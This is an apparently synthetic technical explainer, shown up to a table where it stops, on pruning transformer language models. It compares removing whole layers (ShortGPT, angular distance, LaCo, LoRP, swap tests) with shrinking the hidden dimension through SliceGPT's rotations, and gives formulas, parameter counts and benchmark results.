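# Depth and width redundancy in large language models: what pruning layers and hidden dimensions shows about how transformers use their layers

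## Layers, hidden dimension and what it means to call them redundant

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) deleted about a quarter of the layers from each of four open language models. The shortened models kept more of their benchmark scores than models that other methods had narrowed by a similar amount, so the researchers inferred that such models have "more redundancy in depth than in width".

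A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Almost all of them are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design but differ in their parameters, the numbers set during training. Pruning deletes parts of a trained model so that it is smaller and takes less compute to run. Depth pruning removes whole layers, while width pruning keeps every layer and shrinks the vectors and matrices inside it. Anyone who wants a smaller model needs to know which of the two does less harm. The answer also bears on how these networks compute, because if a quarter of the layers can be removed with little loss in performance, we have to explain what those layers were contributing.

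### From token to prediction

Many pruning experiments use models in the style of Meta's LLaMA (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023). A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's row in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. The length of a row is the hidden dimension, which is 4096 in Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama 2 model.

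Each token's vector then passes up through the stack, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers below have added.

A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. It consists of parallel heads (32 in Llama-2-7B). Each head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from that token and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the tokens' value vectors. An output matrix converts the heads' averages into a vector that is added to the current token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer transforms each token's vector separately.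 It expands the vector into a larger set of intermediate values, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to 4096 numbers.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the layer as a pair of updates, with hₗ for the residual stream that enters layer l:

ĥₗ = hₗ + Attentionₗ(Norm(hₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = ĥₗ + MLPₗ(Norm(ĥₗ))

Norm is a rescaling step. LLaMA models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Each sublayer works on a normalised copy of the stream but adds its output to the unnormalised stream. This arrangement, known as pre-norm, lets the stream grow with depth, so later additions tend to be small relative to it. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix called the output head, which turns the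 4096 numbers into one score per vocabulary entry. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

Depth pruning is possible because each layer adds its output to its input. If layer l is removed, hₗ₊₁ equals hₗ. The next layer still receives a vector of the right length, without layer l's two additions, and no other matrix has to change. Removing a hidden dimension means changing the matrices in every sublayer, since they all read from the same stream and add their output to it. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and they expect the demand for it to be high. In Llama-2-7B, about 352,000 MLP neurons (11,008 in each of 32 layers) communicate through 4096 dimensions, or about 86 neurons per dimension. This gives some reason to expect, before any experiment, that the hidden dimension will be harder to cut than the number of layers. The reason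 is weak, because Elhage and colleagues also found that the embedding and the output head of large models mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for the layers.

### Three widths and a parameter count

"Width" can refer to the hidden dimension, the inner dimension of the MLP (11,008 in Llama-2-7B) or the number of attention heads (32 in the same model, each working with vectors of length 128). *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) writes out the matrices of a LLaMA-style layer. Attention has four matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. The MLP has three. The gate and up matrices each expand the vector, and the down matrix maps the product of the two expanded vectors back to the hidden dimension. The sizes below follow from Llama-2-7B's configuration file on Hugging Face.

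| Matrix | Shape | Parameters | Widths that set its shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value (each) | 4096 × 4096 | 16.8M | hidden dimension × heads |
| Attention output | 4096 × 4096 | 16.8M | heads × hidden dimension |
| MLP gate, up (each) | 4096 × 11,008 | 45.1M | hidden dimension × MLP inner dimension |
| MLP down | 11,008 × 4096 | 45.1M | MLP inner dimension × hidden dimension |
| Embedding (one per model) | 32,000 × 4096 | 131M | vocabulary × hidden dimension |
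| Output head (one per model) | 4096 × 32,000 | 131M | hidden dimension × vocabulary |

All four attention matrices are full size here, because only the larger models of that generation share keys and values across heads (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Each layer has 4 × 4096 × 4096, or about 67 million, parameters in attention and 3 × 4096 × 11,008, or about 135 million, in the MLP. That makes 202 million per layer, two thirds of them in the MLP, and 6.48 billion across 32 layers. The embedding and the output head bring the total to 6.74 billion. The normalisation factors are too few to change these figures.

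The nine layers that Men and colleagues removed from this model hold 1.82 billion parameters, or 27% of the total. Shrinking only the hidden dimension, with the heads and the MLP inner dimension unchanged, would save the same amount if it were cut by 27%, from 4096 to about 2990. The percentages match because every matrix in the table has exactly one side set by the hidden dimension, so the parameter count is proportional to it. Shrinking only the MLP inner dimension would require a 42% cut, from 11,008 to about 6,380. Removing only heads would barely save enough, even with 27 of the 32 removed from every layer.

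These operations are very different, and a result for one may not hold for the others. *Compression Trinity* (2026) compares reducing the number of layers with halving the MLP inner dimension. It leaves attention whole, which the paper says favours width. Models with equal parameter counts can also differ in speed. In tests on Llama-2-7B, *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports that throughput and latency improve steadily as layers are removed, but that width pruning brings limited gains.

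### Redundant in what sense

Men and colleagues chose their layers with a measure they call Block Influence (BI):

BIₗ = 1 − average of (hₗ · hₗ₊₁) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖hₗ₊₁‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after the layer, which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The average runs over the tokens of a calibration set, a small sample of text. A BI near zero means that the layer hardly changes the stream's direction. Representational redundancy means that a layer changes the residual stream little, whatever the effect of removing it. Functional redundancy means that removing the layer barely lowers the model's score on a stated test, which a low BI does not establish by itself.

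Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that the layer with the lowest BI score can be essential to a model's accuracy. For any labelled dataset with distinct inputs and any positive score, however small, they construct a transformer that answers everything correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has exactly that score. Deleting that layer reduces accuracy to zero, because later layers amplify the tiny change it makes. The other layers make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer, which raises their scores without making them useful.

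An existence proof doesn't show whether trained models behave like this, but at least one does in part. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open model, barely changes the stream, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets, and to chance level on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Across the 28 middle layers of three models, removing layers with higher scores tended to lower accuracy more, but the correlation was moderate in Pythia (0.46 in absolute value), weak in Mistral (0.23) and very weak in OLMo (0.15). The paper also reports that cosine scores put a layer at the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. That figure makes the scores look worse than they are, because any measure that takes little compute would struggle to give a layer's exact rank among 28. Counting only substantial errors, the figure is 53.6%, which is still poor.

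Functional redundancy depends on the test. OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems when its layer 14 was removed, but about 1% on a set of coding instructions. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed seven or nine layers from three models of about 8 billion parameters. They chose the layers either by how well the pruned model predicted web text or by how clearly it preferred the right answers to commonsense questions. The layers chosen using web text formed a mostly continuous block in the middle and later part of the stack, while those chosen using the questions were more scattered. They conclude that redundancy is not an intrinsic property of a trained model. This seems right, though they changed the text and the scoring rule together, so they cannot separate the two effects.

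Whether a layer counts as redundant also depends on the intervention. *No Free Swap* (2026) distinguishes between deleting a layer, replacing it with another, and interchanging two layers, and shows that replacement and interchange can identify different layers as redundant. In what follows, "redundant" means redundant under deletion unless stated otherwise.

Results also depend on whether the network is retrained after pruning. One-shot pruning leaves the remaining parameters unchanged, so it measures how well the network performs without the removed part. Retraining adjusts those parameters, so a comparison after retraining measures how much of the lost ability each smaller network can recover with a given amount of training. A network can fail when a part is removed in one shot but recover with little retraining. Men and colleagues made their comparison without retraining, although one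 of the rival width methods normally includes it.

Even one-shot results conflict on whether pruning depth or width does more harm. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* finds that removing layers from Llama-2-7B harms text prediction less than three width-pruning methods do. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) finds the reverse for LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text. After a 15% cut, LLaVA kept 91% of its performance when its layers were narrowed and 72% when layers were removed. With retraining, preliminary curves in *Compression Trinity* show no significant difference between depth and width pruning for Llama-2-7B and two Gemma models.

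### Three kinds of test

The oldest test is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, define it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on the tokenizer because N counts tokens. A pruned model keeps the original model's tokenizer, so their perplexities can be compared directly. This doesn't hold for a Llama model and a Qwen model, which use different tokenizers.

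Multiple-choice tests usually score a model on the probabilities it assigns to the candidate answers, not on text it writes. The tester appends each answer to the question, adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and takes the answer with the highest total as the model's choice. Longer answers get lower totals, so testers often divide by length. A pruned model can "retain" much of its score just by guessing. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with four options per question, guessing would score 25%, which is 55% of the 45.4% that Men and colleagues measured for the intact Llama-2-7B. Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Biderman and colleagues measured Mistral-7B at 50% on ARC-Challenge with one common prompt style and 72% with another, a gap larger than many of the effects of pruning.

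Pruned models with very different perplexities can score about the same on multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues scored each layer of Qwen3-8B once and removed the nine that looked least important. Removing the layers chosen using web text raised average perplexity from 16 to 32. Removing those chosen using commonsense questions raised it to about 54,000, which makes the model useless for predicting text. Yet the two pruned models averaged 54.7% and 53.3% on six question sets, compared with 74.1% for the intact model and about 37.5% for guessing. A model that can no longer predict ordinary text may therefore still rank a few given answers better than chance.

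The remaining test is generation, in which the model produces its answer token by token and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early error can spoil everything after it. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the resulting models on MMLU by likelihood and by generation. Under likelihood scoring, accuracy fell mainly when the earliest layers were removed, and most layers looked dispensable. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deeper layers also reduced accuracy substantially. Song and colleagues attribute this to the demands of multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency. Some of the drop may instead come from grading, since a generated answer also fails if the grading program cannot find it in the text.

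The way models are tested can even reverse the ranking of unpruned models. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B scores slightly higher than Qwen-2.5-3B on MMLU when answers are scored by likelihood, but lower when the models generate their answers. Men and colleagues average over thirteen benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and list as a limitation that removing layers did more harm on generative tasks.

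## Removing layers: how they are chosen and how many can go

Researchers usually begin depth pruning by running the intact model on a calibration set of text. They record the residual stream at every depth and compute a score for each layer. They then remove the lowest-scoring layers and pass the stream that would have entered a removed layer directly to the next remaining layer. Men and colleagues took their calibration text from PG19, a collection of books. Their procedure needs no labelled examples or training.

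Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, explain why a model might survive this. Losing one layer would matter little if the layers' additions to the stream were independent, but each layer reads a stream that contains everything added below it. In a 32-layer model numbered from 0, deleting layer 5 changes the input of layers 6 to 31, while deleting layer 29 changes the input of only layers 30 and 31. Gromov and colleagues therefore predicted that later layers would be easier to remove, and that the output of a removable run of layers would be close to its input.

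### Scoring the layers

Block Influence (BI) is the simplest of the common scores, and it is low when a layer barely changes the direction of the residual stream. A single pass over the calibration set scores every layer, and Men and colleagues remove the lowest-scoring layers first. They also tried ranking layers by the size of what each one adds relative to its output, which worked almost as well. Removing layers from the last one backwards, without measuring anything, did well on MMLU but gave relatively poor perplexity.

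BI treats each layer in isolation. Nine layers that each turn the stream slightly in the same direction would all have low scores, yet together they could turn it a long way. Gromov and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the stream at the two ends of a run of n consecutive layers:

d(hₗ, hₗ₊ₙ) = (1/π) arccos( (hₗ · hₗ₊ₙ) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖hₗ₊ₙ‖) )

This angular distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposite. The method uses only the last token of each text, because only that token's stream can depend on the whole text, and averages the distance over many texts. For a chosen n, it computes the distance for every possible starting layer and deletes the run of n layers with the smallest distance. When n is 1, the distance measures much the same thing as BI. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.95 gives a BI of 0.05 and an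 angular distance of about 0.10. The drawback is that the deleted layers must be adjacent.

Both scores measure representational redundancy. The perplexity test measures functional redundancy directly, by deleting one layer, running the shortened model on the calibration set and recording how badly it predicts the text. The test then restores that layer and repeats the process with the next one, so a 32-layer model needs 32 runs.

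The effects of single deletions do not simply add up, however. In *No Free Swap*, deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 of GPT-2-Medium one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. Deleting all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17% sum of the separate increases. One remedy is to delete the best candidate, score the remaining layers again and repeat. Kim and colleagues compared this "greedy" search and five more elaborate ones with ranking the layers once, and found small gains in accuracy. For seven deletions from LLaMA-3-8B, chosen using commonsense questions, a single ranking took 9 minutes and left accuracy at 58.0%, while the most accurate search took 71 minutes and left it at 60.9%.

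A more thorough search for layers to remove can give worse results on text it was not optimised for. Kim and colleagues removed nine layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B, choosing them to minimise perplexity on C4, a large sample of web text. Greedy search gave lower perplexity than the single ranking on C4 (21.7 against 22.7) but much higher perplexity on LAMBADA, a different set of passages (93 against 41). Some of the layers it removed mattered little for predicting C4 but were important for predicting LAMBADA.

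### Merging layers instead of deleting them

Yang, Cao and Zhao (2024), in *LaCo*, fold several layers into one. If θₗ stands for all the parameters of layer l, their method replaces it with

θₗ* = θₗ + (θₗ₊₁ − θₗ) + (θₗ₊₂ − θₗ) + … + (θₗ₊ₘ − θₗ)

and discards the m layers above it. The idea is to keep what distinguishes each discarded layer from layer l. With m = 1 the formula reduces to θₗ₊₁, so merging two layers amounts to deleting the lower one. With m = 2 it gives θₗ₊₁ + θₗ₊₂ − θₗ, which matches none of the original layers.

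The algorithm starts near the top of the stack and makes a trial merge. It runs a few sentences (ten from Wikipedia, for Llama 2) through the merged model and the original, and computes the average cosine similarity between their final outputs. If this exceeds a threshold, the algorithm keeps the merge and moves down a set number of layers. Otherwise it undoes the merge and tries again one layer lower. The user cannot specify how many layers to remove, and has to adjust the threshold until the model reaches the desired size.

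Yang and colleagues reduced Llama-2-7B from 32 layers to 23 and kept 80% of its average benchmark score. They reduced Llama-2-13B from 40 layers to 30 and kept 85%. They also write that the method can remove 30 to 50% of layers while maintaining performance, but their results do not support this. With 17 layers left, Llama-2-7B's average score fell from 46.6 to 30.0, and guessing would score about 25 on several of the tests.

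Merging has no clear advantage over deletion. Using Yang and colleagues' benchmarks and model sizes, Men and colleagues found that deletion kept more of the average score than merging in all four models, by 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points. The main exception was XSum, a summarisation test, on which Llama-2-7B scored 15.6 after merging and 0.7 after deletion, compared with about 19.5 when intact. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed seven or eleven layers from each of five newer models. Deletion by BI gave lower perplexity in two and merging in three, though one of those three differences was negligible.

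### The middle of the stack and its ends

Before removing layers in bulk, Men and colleagues deleted them one at a time from Llama-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, a mainly Chinese model. Most deletions did little harm. The layers that mattered least were in the middle and later parts of the model, while the first few layers and the last one mattered most. Removing layers with higher BI also tended to do more damage. The nine layers selected by BI in Llama-2-7B are layers 21 to 29, which leaves the last two in place. In the other three models, the selected layers are also consecutive and stop before the end.

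The importance of the last layer surprised the researchers. They had argued that pre-norm makes later layers change the stream less and less, which would make the last layer the most dispensable of all. To find out what it contributes, they removed its two sublayers separately and measured perplexity on 100 samples from PG19:

| Removed from the last layer of Llama-2-7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
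| Attention sublayer | 7.65 |
| MLP sublayer | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

Nearly all of the damage comes from losing the MLP. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works as part of the token classifier and belongs more with the output head than with the layers below. This is plausible because no later layer uses what the last MLP adds, so its output can affect only the final scores. The experiment is not conclusive, though, because it covers one model and has no comparison with the MLPs of other layers.

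Gromov and colleagues found the same exception in most of their models. The angular distance was smallest across blocks of consecutive later layers, but blocks that included the last layer had distances at or near the maximum. They advise never removing the last layer.

### How many layers can go

The answer depends heavily on the test. Men and colleagues removed increasing numbers of layers from a copy of Llama-2-7B stored at reduced numerical precision, with no retraining:

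| Layers removed (of 32) | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.03 | 43.2 |
| 1 | 8.37 | 42.9 |
| 3 | 9.44 | 42.3 |
| 4 | 10.24 | 41.6 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 43.2 |
| 8 | 22.29 | 41.7 |
| 9 | 40.78 | 43.4 |

Nine layers are redundant if judged by the MMLU column. But the perplexity column shows that removing even three makes the model clearly worse at predicting text, and removing nine makes its perplexity five times as high.

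Gromov and colleagues tested seven models with between 32 and 80 layers: Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen at 7 and 14 billion, Mistral-7B, and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. They removed the run of layers with the smallest angular distance and then, in most experiments, repaired the model with a little finetuning, which they call healing. They used QLoRA, which stores the original parameters in 4 bits each, leaves them fixed and trains small added matrices. Healing used 164 or 328 million tokens of C4, less than 0.02% of the roughly two trillion tokens used to train Llama 2 originally. Each experiment fitted on one GPU.

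As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU stayed almost level and then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came at 45 to 55% of layers in the Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, showed the same pattern. Healing raised the scores modestly and delayed the drop slightly. Within the Llama-2 family, the larger models tolerated pruning better. The researchers suggest that small models may have had more training relative to their size, which would leave fewer parameters idle, or that deep models have more layers to spare.

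Without healing, the loss on text prediction (the logarithm of perplexity) jumped at about the same point as the question-answering scores fell. With healing, the jump disappeared, and the loss rose slowly and steadily with each layer removed. In Llama-2-70B this continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone, far beyond the point at which MMLU scores fell to chance. Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing removes the jump in loss but not the drop in question-answering scores. Part of the reason may be that very little web text depends on the kind of knowledge that MMLU tests, so a model can lose that knowledge with only a small increase in average loss.

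Gromov and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no calibration set: remove the deepest layers, but keep the last. On Llama-2-70B, accuracy fell quickly towards chance without healing, but after healing it nearly matched that of the models pruned by angular distance. The choice of layers therefore matters much less after some finetuning. They infer that the finetuning repairs the join between the two remaining parts of the model and teaches it little that is new. That seems right, since a few hundred million tokens of web text could hardly teach a model the contents of MMLU.

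Gromov and colleagues offer two explanations for the results: either current training methods don't make proper use of the parameters in deeper layers, or the shallower layers store most of the knowledge needed to answer these questions. Performance on grade-school arithmetic and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, got worse as soon as any layers were removed from Llama-2-70B. Removing layers should do little harm on any test if the deeper layers are idle, so this favours the second explanation, in which the deeper layers do work that MMLU doesn't require.

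They also tested whether deeper layers matter when a model must write many tokens before it answers. When the model wrote out its reasoning on MMLU, accuracy again stayed level over a wide range of pruning. But this is a weak test, because the intact model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% when it answered directly, and so had less accuracy to lose.

The Llama-2 models are unusually tolerant of pruning. *SimDiff* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used BI to remove layers from three models without retraining. Perplexity rose fairly gradually in Llama-2-7B, but Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed once a critical number of layers had been removed. Yun and colleagues report that removing seven layers from Llama-3.1-8B using BI raised its average perplexity on three collections of text from 8.5 to 67, and removing nine raised it to more than 2,000. Average accuracy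 on nine question sets fell from 67.8% to 57.1% with seven layers removed and to 41.3% with nine.

Chen and colleagues suspect that BI fails partly because cosine similarity ignores length, so a layer that doubled every vector would have a BI of zero. They combine BI with a measure of how far each layer moves the stream, and decide how to weight the two by testing perplexity on a small sample. On Llama-2-7B, this raised the share of the benchmark score kept after a 25% cut from 88% to 91%, a modest gain on a model for which BI already worked well.

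The effect of removing layers also depends on the model's architecture. When Men and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from two non-transformer language models, Mamba-2.8B kept 90% of its average score and RWKV-7B kept 73%. The Mamba figure is misleadingly high because the intact model already scored close to chance on several tests, including 26.3% on MMLU.

### Is there a fixed list of redundant layers?

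If redundancy were a property of the model, every reasonable method should choose roughly the same layers to remove. This held only partly in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, where using web-text perplexity or commonsense questions as the objective led to different choices of layers. Under the perplexity objective, their seven search methods agreed fairly well on the two LLaMA models, where a typical pair shared about five of seven layers, but on Qwen3-8B a typical pair shared fewer than four.

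Choosing layers with commonsense questions instead of web text did not consistently make the pruned model better at commonsense questions. With a single ranking of layers, it gave higher accuracy in three of six comparisons (three models, with seven or nine layers removed), and web text gave higher accuracy in the other three. Across all the experiments, changing the objective moved accuracy by at most 5.8 percentage points, while changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5. The objective clearly affects which layers are removed and how well the pruned model predicts text. Its effect on accuracy is less clear, and Kim and colleagues ran each setting only once.

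Other studies suggest that the scoring rule matters more than the calibration text. Yun and colleagues' similarity-based method picked the same seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B whether the calibration text came from C4 or WikiText-2, and whether it had 32 samples or 512. The same was true of Qwen3-8B. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* reports that different calibration texts give similar results under mild pruning but diverge under heavier pruning. These studies all used general prose, whereas Hinostroza and colleagues calibrated on the training questions of particular benchmarks and tested the pruned models on others. Calibrating on one benchmark worked well for some others, but no other benchmark worked well for MMLU or BoolQ.

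Which layers are candidates for removal also depends on the model family. Yun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the inputs of every pair of layers in five models. Their published scores imply an average similarity of about 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.52 in OLMo-3-7B, 0.53 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 0.62 in Qwen3-8B and 0.64 in Qwen3-14B. In the Llama model, mainly nearby layers receive similar inputs, while in the Qwen models even distant layers do, so the Qwen models' candidates for removal are spread through the stack.

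Their pruning method, LoRP, puts layers with similar inputs into two to four groups. It removes the most typical layer of each group, then takes further layers from whichever group still has the most internal similarity. They compared it with SLEB and Shortened LLaMA, two earlier methods for removing layers, by taking seven layers from each model:

| Model | Method | Layers removed | Average perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
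|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SLEB | 10–12, 19, 24–26 | 679 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shortened LLaMA | 8–12, 25, 26 | 18.6 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRP | 10, 22–27 | 42.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | SLEB | 2, 15, 16, 20, 21, 26, 32 | 79.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Shortened LLaMA | 2, 15–18, 20, 21 | 21.1 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRP | 3, 11, 20, 29–32 | 27.9 | 56.7 |

All three methods removed layers 10, 25 and 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, but the only layer of Qwen3-8B that they all removed was layer 20. In both models, the list of removed layers that gives the best perplexity differs from the one that gives the best accuracy. The Qwen lists also include layer 2 or 3, so early layers are not always indispensable.

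*No Free Swap* approaches the question through pairs of layers. Its replacement test copies one layer's parameters into the other's position, and its interchange test makes the two layers trade places. Both measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. If a pair passes with little change, the method treats one of its members as redundant and deletes it. The paper removed three layers from each of two models and measured perplexity on the same 5,000 words of WikiText-2:

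| How the layers were chosen | Llama-3.1-8B: layers | Rise in perplexity | Qwen3-8B: layers | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange test | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% |
| Replacement test | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% |
| SLEB | 10, 11, 25 | 28.3% | 17, 18, 19 | 11.2% |
| Random | 14, 19, 22 | 40.4% | 10, 20, 25 | 17.2% |
| BI | 2, 3, 5 | 489.5% | 7, 11, 17 | 20.3% |

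Removing the layers chosen by the replacement test degraded Qwen3-8B almost five times as much as removing those chosen by the interchange test. The comparison somewhat favours interchange, because its 10.2% degradation comes from a version that picks all its layers from one region of similar layers. With a version that spreads them out, the degradation was 15.3%, still less than a third of the figure for replacement.

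The BI result for Llama-3.1-8B conflicts with what Men and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B, where BI selected consecutive later layers. The newer model, the calibration text or the way of computing the score could each explain the difference. Whatever the cause, BI does not reliably identify layers that are safe to remove.

The other Llama-3.1-8B results are harder to reconcile with a fixed list. Removing layers 24 to 26, layers 9 to 11, or a random set of 14, 19 and 22 raised perplexity by about 40% in each case, although the three sets have no layers in common. This suggests that the layers between the two ends can partly substitute for one another. The choice matters more when more layers are removed. With five layers removed, the sets chosen by both swap tests raised perplexity by about 85%, while a random set that included layer 3 raised it by 142%. For a given task, a model usually has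 some layers it can spare, but which ones depends on the test, the scoring rule and the layers already removed.

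## Reducing the hidden dimension: how it is done and what it costs

Removing a single entry of the residual stream changes every large matrix in the model (226 in Llama-2-7B), while removing a layer does not. The simplest method picks some of the stream's 4096 entries, which pruning papers call channels, and deletes the matching row or column from each matrix.

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) planned to use a simple baseline that deletes the rows or columns of the weight matrices with the smallest norm. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose into the thousands after a few deletions. Their method first changes the coordinates of the residual stream so that the entries it deletes hold little of the stream's total size.

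### Rotating the stream before cutting it

Let x be the stream vector of one token, written as a row, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which means that QQᵀ is the identity. Multiplying x by Q rotates it, which changes its entries but not its length. The learned factors in RMSNorm would interfere with a rotation, so SliceGPT first moves them into the matrices that read the normalised stream. What remains of RMSNorm depends only on the vector's length, and with d for the hidden dimension:

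RMSNorm(xQ) Qᵀ = √d · xQQᵀ / ‖xQ‖ = √d · x / ‖x‖ = RMSNorm(x)

Rotating, normalising and rotating back therefore gives the same result as normalising alone. This makes it possible to build the rotation into the weights:

- The embedding E becomes EQ, so the stream starts out rotated.
- Every matrix W that reads the stream becomes QᵀW. A sublayer then computes (xQ)(QᵀW) = xW, the same numbers as before, so its attention weights and nonlinear function give the same results.
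- Every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes WQ, so its output is rotated in the same way as the stream it joins.
- The output head H becomes QᵀH, which undoes the rotation.

The new model has different weights but exactly the same outputs, a property Ashkboos and colleagues call computational invariance. It holds for any Q, so they can choose one that makes cutting easy.

They choose it by principal component analysis (PCA). They run a calibration set through the model, collect the normalised stream vectors as the rows of a matrix X, and compute XᵀX. The eigenvectors of this matrix are a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the total squared size of the calibration vectors along its direction. Using the eigenvectors as the columns of Q, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, puts the largest components of the stream first. Slicing by 25% then means deleting the last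 quarter of the coordinates. (Standard PCA subtracts the mean first, and this version does not, so "variance" below means average squared size.)

A two-dimensional example shows how rotating first reduces the error from deleting a dimension. Suppose the calibration set has two tokens, with stream vectors (4, 2) and (2, 4), whose squared entries add up to 40. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 36, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4. In the rotated coordinates, the tokens are (4.24, 1.41) and (4.24, −1.41). Deleting the second coordinate leaves 4.24 for both, which is (3, 3) in the original coordinates. The squared error is 2 per token. The total of 4 equals the deleted eigenvalue and is 10% of 40. Deleting the second entry without rotating would give an error of 4 + 16 = 20, or 50%.

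Even so, the two tokens now have identical vectors. A later matrix that adds the two entries still gets 6 for each token, but one that subtracts the second entry from the first now gets 0 for both instead of 2 and −2. PCA minimises the error in the stream regardless of which parts of it later layers use.

### Why the saving is smaller than the cut

Ashkboos and colleagues found that a single rotation was not enough for the whole model, because the stream's main directions vary with depth. They therefore compute a separate rotation Q at every sublayer, working from the first to the last and using the stream that the already modified layers produce.

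This creates a problem in the residual connection, the path that carries the stream around a sublayer. The stream arrives in the old coordinates, Qₗ₋₁, and the sublayer's output is in the new ones, Qₗ, so the two cannot be added. SliceGPT inserts the matrix Qₗ₋₁ᵀQₗ into the path to convert the stream to the new coordinates. The path has no weights that this matrix could be merged into, so the model has to store it and multiply by it for every token.

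Ashkboos and colleagues give a size of about 51.6 billion parameters for Llama-2-70B after 30% slicing. The original has 69 billion, so the saving is 25%. For Llama-2-7B the cost follows from the matrix shapes. There are 64 residual connections, and each needs a square matrix as wide as the sliced stream:

| Slicing | Original matrices after slicing | Inserted matrices | Total | Change from 6.74B |
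|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.06B | 0.87B | 6.93B | +3% |
| 20% | 5.39B | 0.69B | 6.08B | −10% |
| 25% | 5.05B | 0.60B | 5.66B | −16% |
| 30% | 4.72B | 0.53B | 5.24B | −22% |

Slicing by 10% makes the model larger, and slicing reduces its size only above about 12%. (The same count for the 70B model gives 53.5 billion parameters, somewhat more than the published figure.) Comparing a 25% slice with the removal of 25% of layers therefore gives SliceGPT a larger model. The sliced models do run faster. Slicing Llama-2-70B by 25% cut the time per token from 125 to 110 milliseconds on A100 GPUs, and the model fitted on three GPUs instead of four.

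*SPAP* (2025) describes another method, DISP-LLM, that avoids the inserted matrices by giving each weight matrix its own selection of coordinates.

### SliceGPT's results

Ashkboos and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and average accuracy on five multiple-choice sets, on which guessing would score 35%. They calibrated either on WikiText-2 or on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. None of these models had any retraining:

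| Model | Slicing | Perplexity (WikiText-2 calibration) | Accuracy, WikiText-2 calibration (%) | Accuracy, Alpaca calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | none | 5.47 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| | 20% | 6.64 | 58.2 | 63.7 |
| | 25% | 7.24 | 55.5 | 60.9 |
| | 30% | 8.12 | 51.5 | 57.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | none | 4.88 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| | 20% | 5.81 | 63.5 | 67.4 |
| | 25% | 6.30 | 58.9 | 65.4 |
| | 30% | 6.99 | 55.2 | 62.3 |
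| Llama-2-70B | none | 3.32 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| | 20% | 4.25 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| | 25% | 4.60 | 69.8 | 73.6 |
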